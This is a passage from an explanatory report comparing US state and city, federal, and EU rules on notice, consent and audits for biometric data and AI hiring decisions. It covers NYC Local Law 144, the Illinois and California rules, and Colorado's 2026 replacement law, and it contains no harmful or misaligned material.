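The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 came closest to a compromise. It included a limited right to sue and gave companies 45 days to correct a problem. It would have overridden most state privacy laws but explicitly exempted BIPA. A House committee approved it by a large majority, but neither chamber voted on it. Industry groups objected to the private suits, and Californians feared that it would weaken their own law.

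The main Republican bill of 2026, the SECURE Data Act, drops that compromise. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), the bill contains no private right of action and would leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. It would override all state laws related to its provisions, which seems to include BIPA. Companies would need opt-in consent for sensitive data, but targeted advertising and the sale of other data would be allowed unless people opted out.

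The bill would also limit companies to collecting what is reasonably necessary for the purposes they have disclosed, so a company that discloses broader purposes could collect more. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC told the hearing in June that this limit relies on policies that "few consumers read and no consumer has the power to change". Some Republicans also had doubts, including Cliff Bentz of Oregon, who said he often scrolls quickly through such policies and clicks yes.

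Legislation on children's privacy has moved faster. The House passed a bill on children's online privacy and safety in June, but Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reports that key senators opposed it as too weak to hold large technology companies accountable. In September, a House subcommittee set aside a proposed social media ban for children and advanced a parental consent requirement instead, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

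By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general privacy law, so BIPA and its right to sue remained in force. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

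## How notice and opt-out rules written for AI have worked

BIPA covers only biometric data, but legislators have since written notice rules for AI decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview. Most of these rules are too new to have a track record. New York City's law on hiring software is the best documented, because both researchers and state auditors have checked what happened under it.

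### New York City's law on hiring software

The city has enforced Local Law 144 since 5 July 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools", software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score or sort people for a job or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties for an employer that uses such a tool:

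- An independent auditor must check it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity.
- The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- The employer must tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing the figure, although the employer may be breaking other laws.

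The notice must also explain how to ask for a different selection process. DLA Piper calls this a right to opt out, but *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that the employer doesn't have to offer an alternative unless another law requires one, for example for a disabled applicant. Applicants not covered by such a law can be sure of avoiding the software only if they don't apply.

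### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for employers' audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. They found 18 audits and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

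The documents were hard to find, even for students with training and a reason to look. The students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 or more pages, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. Employers put the documents in page footers, careers FAQs and downloadable files, among privacy policies and diversity statements.

The study probably undercounts notices, because employers may email them after somebody applies, and the students didn't apply. It may overstate how often employers in general post audits, since the researchers drew their sample from a list that included companies they already knew had posted one. Most of the other companies had hired Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

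### Null compliance

The 5% audit rate may reflect the law's limited scope rather than mass disobedience. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that companies largely decide for themselves whether they are covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

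Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". When an employer has posted nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law. It might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that it is exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. The rate that matters is

compliance = employers that posted an audit ÷ employers the law covers

and nobody knows the bottom number. If the law covered 5% of the 391 employers, or about 20, then 18 audits would mean that roughly 90% complied. If it covered 60%, or about 235, fewer than 8% did.

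This is much less of a problem under BIPA, because a worker who uses a fingerprint clock knows about the scan, and the employer can't avoid the law by saying it gave the fingerprint little weight. A rejected job applicant may not know that software scored her, and she doesn't know how much the score counted.

Wright and colleagues would apply the rules to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. That would include some employers who barely look at the score, but an inspector could determine whether the rules apply without having to judge how much the employer relies on it.

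Employers also have a financial reason to post nothing. The highest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. An unfavourable audit could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

The law may still have changed some behaviour that a count of audits does not show. One employer told the researchers that it used these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, much as Sony kept its robot dog out of Illinois. Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is making employers consider what their software does and whether they need it.

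### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) had collected 116 audits by November 2024, and some reports contained several. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software wouldn't count as a decision tool, so the gap doesn't measure the rate of violation.

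Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386. The results are closer than they look, because an audit contains many ratios and the first figure counts every audit with at least one low ratio. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later collection of audits.

Missing data is a more serious problem. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits left some people out for that reason. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that everyone with missing data belonged to one group:

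selected ÷ (applicants + missing) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants known to be Asian, another 50 applicants gave no race, and the most selected group has a selection rate of 50%. The reported impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8, exactly at the threshold. But if all 50 applicants of unknown race were Asian, the true selection rate for Asian applicants could be anywhere from 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, if none of the 50 were selected, to 90 ÷ 150, or 60%, if all of them were. The true ratio could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Under this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead spread the missing people across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

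An audit may also include little or no data from the employer that posts it. The city lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, or use test data if there isn't enough real data. At least one audit used random scores for imaginary applicants, which can't show how the tool treats real applicants.

Pooling results across jobs can hide discrimination even when the data are good. Suppose a tool favours white applicants for management jobs and Black applicants for cleaning jobs. The two effects could cancel out in the total, making the tool look fair. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study which found that tools can pass audits while discriminating by race and role.

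None of the reports that Wright and colleagues read included enough explanation to help an applicant decide anything. Even a clear report would cover only the software. Nobody has to publish an impact ratio for the human recruiter who would read the application instead, and that recruiter might be more biased.

### How the city handled complaints

Applicants can't sue under Local Law 144, but they can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In September 2024 the department said it had received no complaints about the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

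In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller described as ineffective the first two years of enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring software. The Comptroller's staff had made test calls to the city's information line to complain about hiring software, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

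The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, involving the auditors' independence, the data, the methods and how companies posted the results. All 32 had published something, so an employer that posted nothing was less likely to attract attention than one that had tried to comply.

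The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is weak reassurance because, under null compliance, violations leave little evidence for an agency that waits for complaints. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of calls and closer reading of audits. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but they write for DCI Consulting, one of the firms that employers hire to do these audits.

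That expectation has become more plausible under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and an early focus on algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them. No penalty under Local Law 144 seems to have become public yet.

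### Two Illinois laws on AI in hiring

Illinois regulated hiring software before New York did, through the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since January 2020. Like BIPA, the act relies on notice and consent. According to National Law Review's *Stop the Camera! New Limits on Facial Recognition Technology for Interviews*, an employer that wants AI to analyse a recorded interview must first tell the applicant, explain how the technology works and what kinds of characteristics it considers, and get the applicant's consent. The employer must also delete the video within 30 days if the applicant asks.

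Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act doesn't define artificial intelligence, sets no penalty, and doesn't mention a right to sue. No publicly known case seems to have been brought under it alone. Applicants have sued under BIPA instead. In Deyerler v. HireVue (2024), a federal judge in Chicago let people who had taken video interviews go ahead with claims that the interview software scanned their faces. They would have had much the same case without the video interview law's consent rule.

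Illinois passed the second law, House Bill 3773, in 2024, amending the state's Human Rights Act from January 2026. Employers must give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, but they don't need consent. They may not use AI that discriminates against a protected group, even unintentionally, or use postcodes as a stand-in for such a group. A person can complain to the state's Department of Human Rights and may later sue.

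The Illinois ban has become more important because federal policy has moved the other way. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) criticises the Trump administration for attacking the federal rules on discriminatory effects. Burrows chaired the federal agency that enforced those rules and isn't a neutral observer. Still, Local Law 144 relies heavily on other laws to deal with whatever its audits reveal, so it loses force if federal officials stop investigating discriminatory effects, while the Illinois ban doesn't depend on them.

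### An applicant in Illinois

Suppose Ana applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor in Peoria. The employer's software scores her résumé and then analyses a recorded interview.

1. The employer tells her that it uses AI to screen applicants. She can apply elsewhere, or perhaps rewrite her résumé with the software in mind. She can't demand that a person read it instead.
2. Before the interview, the employer explains the video analysis and asks for her consent. If she refuses, it may not use AI to evaluate her video. But the Act doesn't require it to offer her another kind of interview, so refusing may end her application.
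3. She consents, and the employer rejects her. She can have the video deleted, which doesn't change the decision. Neither Illinois law entitles her to see her score or to have a person reconsider it.
4. She suspects that the software favours men. Suppose it advanced 60 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women. The rates are 30% and 18%, an impact ratio of 0.6, which would be a good start for a discrimination claim. Ana knows only her own result, though, and the employer doesn't have to publish the rest. She has to complain or sue before she has a chance of seeing the figures.
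5. If the figures support her, the employer can still argue that the software measures something the job requires.

The notice does help Ana at the fourth step, because without it she might never have suspected that software was the cause. The ban then lets her act on that suspicion, which she couldn't do under a rule that required only notice.

If hiring software rejected a job applicant because it misread the dates on her résumé, and it made that mistake equally often for everyone, she would probably have no claim. But if it also measured the geometry of her face without a written release, she could seek $1,000 under BIPA without showing that it had treated her unfairly. Illinois law would then give her a much easier case about the scan than about the lost job, though she probably cares more about the job.

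### California's opt-out and its exceptions

California has rules for automated decisions about jobs, pay, loans, housing, education and health care. The state approved them in September 2025 and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

In California, a business must give notice before it uses a system to make decisions about people. The notice must state the specific purpose, how the system reaches a decision and what happens to people who opt out. People can also ask afterwards how the system reached a decision about them. Ana could find out more about her rejection in California than in Illinois.

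Her right to opt out would be much less secure. A business can refuse it in these cases:

- It offers an appeal to a qualified person who has the authority to overturn the decision.
- It uses the system only to judge how well applicants would perform in a job or course, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.
- It uses the system only to assign work or set pay, under the same conditions.

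The exception for hiring covers most uses of hiring software. An employer that believes its tool works and is fair can refuse to let applicants opt out, and Ana has no easy way to test that belief. The appeal is a better substitute for an opt-out, because most applicants probably want a fair decision more than they want to avoid software. An appeal could also correct the misread dates, while an opt-out would help only someone who had foreseen the mistake.

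The rules also apply only if the technology replaces human judgement or comes close to it. They don't cover a system if a person involved in the decision understands the system's output, considers other relevant information and can change the decision. This requires more than having someone click "approve", but whether the requirement is met again depends on what happens inside the company. California could therefore see its own version of null compliance, in which businesses say a human is involved and nobody outside can check.

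California's privacy agency and attorney general will enforce the rules, and people can't sue over a missing notice. The agency can investigate without a complaint, so it could avoid New York City's worst mistake, which was waiting for complaints. Since October 2025, separate civil rights regulations have applied the state's discrimination law to automated hiring. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes "an increasingly complex compliance landscape" for California employers.

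### Colorado drops the duty and keeps the notice

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first broad state law on AI decisions, but it never took effect. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the systems' effects. It would also have required notices and given people rights to correct their data and appeal decisions. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. Legislators couldn't agree on revisions, so they moved the start date from February to June 2026.

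On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, and applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. It keeps requirements for transparency, notice, record keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

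Businesses had complained that the first law was too burdensome, and legislators removed the parts that would have required companies to look for problems and deal with them. Nobody can know whether the assessments would have prevented any discrimination, and New York's experience suggests that some would have been poor. But that experience also gives little reason to expect that notices will get companies to find and address problems. Human review and record keeping are the more promising of the remaining requirements, because a reviewer can correct a mistake and an official can ask for records that an applicant never sees.

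"Materially influence" looks broader than California's test, since software can influence a decision that a person makes. But it still allows the argument that New York employers can make about how much the software counted.

### Notices and bans in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires notice for some systems and forbids others. Its transparency duties are due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and mark AI-generated images, sound and text so that software can detect them. Anyone who uses a system to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must tell the people exposed to it, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally label it.

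These duties don't give people a right to refuse. A customer who learns that the voice on the phone is an AI can ask for a person, but the Act doesn't oblige the company to provide one. The notice still protects people from deception, which is worthwhile even if they can't opt out. A short label shown when somebody starts using a chatbot is also easier to notice than an audit buried in a careers page. It is too early for good evidence on whether companies comply or whether the labels change what people do.

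The EU AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, so employers will have to tell people when it is used to help judge them. The Act also sets duties on accuracy, data and human oversight. All these requirements were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 December 2027, and EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay in May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists that agreement among the pressures that led Colorado to rewrite its own law.

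The EU AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the two most relevant to biometric privacy apply even when people consent. Companies may not build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the web, as Clearview did, or from security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

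That second ban is the clearest difference from Illinois. If Ana's interview software judged from her face whether she seemed enthusiastic, an employer in Illinois could use it once she had agreed, but an employer in France couldn't use it even with her consent. The European rule takes the choice away from applicants who would like to be judged that way, but few applicants are in a position to refuse an employer, so the choice means little.

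National authorities enforce the Act. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for a missing transparency notice. For large companies, the limit is whichever of the two amounts is higher. The maximum fine is therefore larger for breaking a ban than for omitting a notice, while BIPA sets the same damages for both.

### Which features of BIPA the newer rules kept

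| Rule | Opt-in consent | Written release | Fixed damages | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois video interview law | Yes | Form of consent not stated | No | Not mentioned |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No | No | No | No |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | No | No | No | Yes, after a complaint to the state |
| California's decision rules | No, opt-out with exceptions | No | No | No |
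| Colorado's 2026 law | No | No | No | No |
| EU transparency duties | No | No | No | No |

Legislators had a reasonable case for dropping opt-in. An employer that needed every applicant's consent would have to run a second selection process for those who refused, then compare applicants who had been assessed in different ways. Opt-in would also give applicants little protection, because a worker who can't refuse a fingerprint clock could hardly refuse a hiring test.

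Dropping private lawsuits is harder to defend, given what happened in New York. A job applicant there has to notice that software was involved, find out that a law covers it, and file a complaint with the right office, with no prospect of payment. Lawyers had a reason to look for violations on behalf of Illinois workers who used fingerprint clocks, but they have no reason to do so for her.

Simply adding BIPA's damages to a law like New York's wouldn't work well, though. Lawyers would sue over the violations that were easiest to prove, which would again be missing documents. An employer with a biased tool would post its audit and keep using the tool.

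The amended Human Rights Act seems the most promising of these designs because it combines notice with a ban that people can enforce. Its weakness is that discrimination would be hard to prove. Ana would need figures on hundreds of other applicants, and she could recover her actual losses only by connecting them to the discrimination. Illinois could help by requiring employers to keep selection rates for each job and give them to the Department of Human Rights on request. The new AI provisions seem to have produced no public rulings in their first eleven months.

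### Could Washington override the state rules?

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The group is right that an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Officials can ask a judge to strike one down, and Congress can pass a law that displaces it.

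A bipartisan draft bill in the House would have preempted state AI laws for three years, but accounts of its scope differ. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as overriding state AI laws, while GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as covering state laws on AI development. New York's and Illinois's hiring rules might survive the narrower version, because they govern how an employer uses a model rather than how a company trains it.

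Congress had not enacted such an override by early December 2026, so the state and city rules remain in place. The uncertainty can still weaken them, because employers have less reason to spend money complying with a rule they think may soon disappear.
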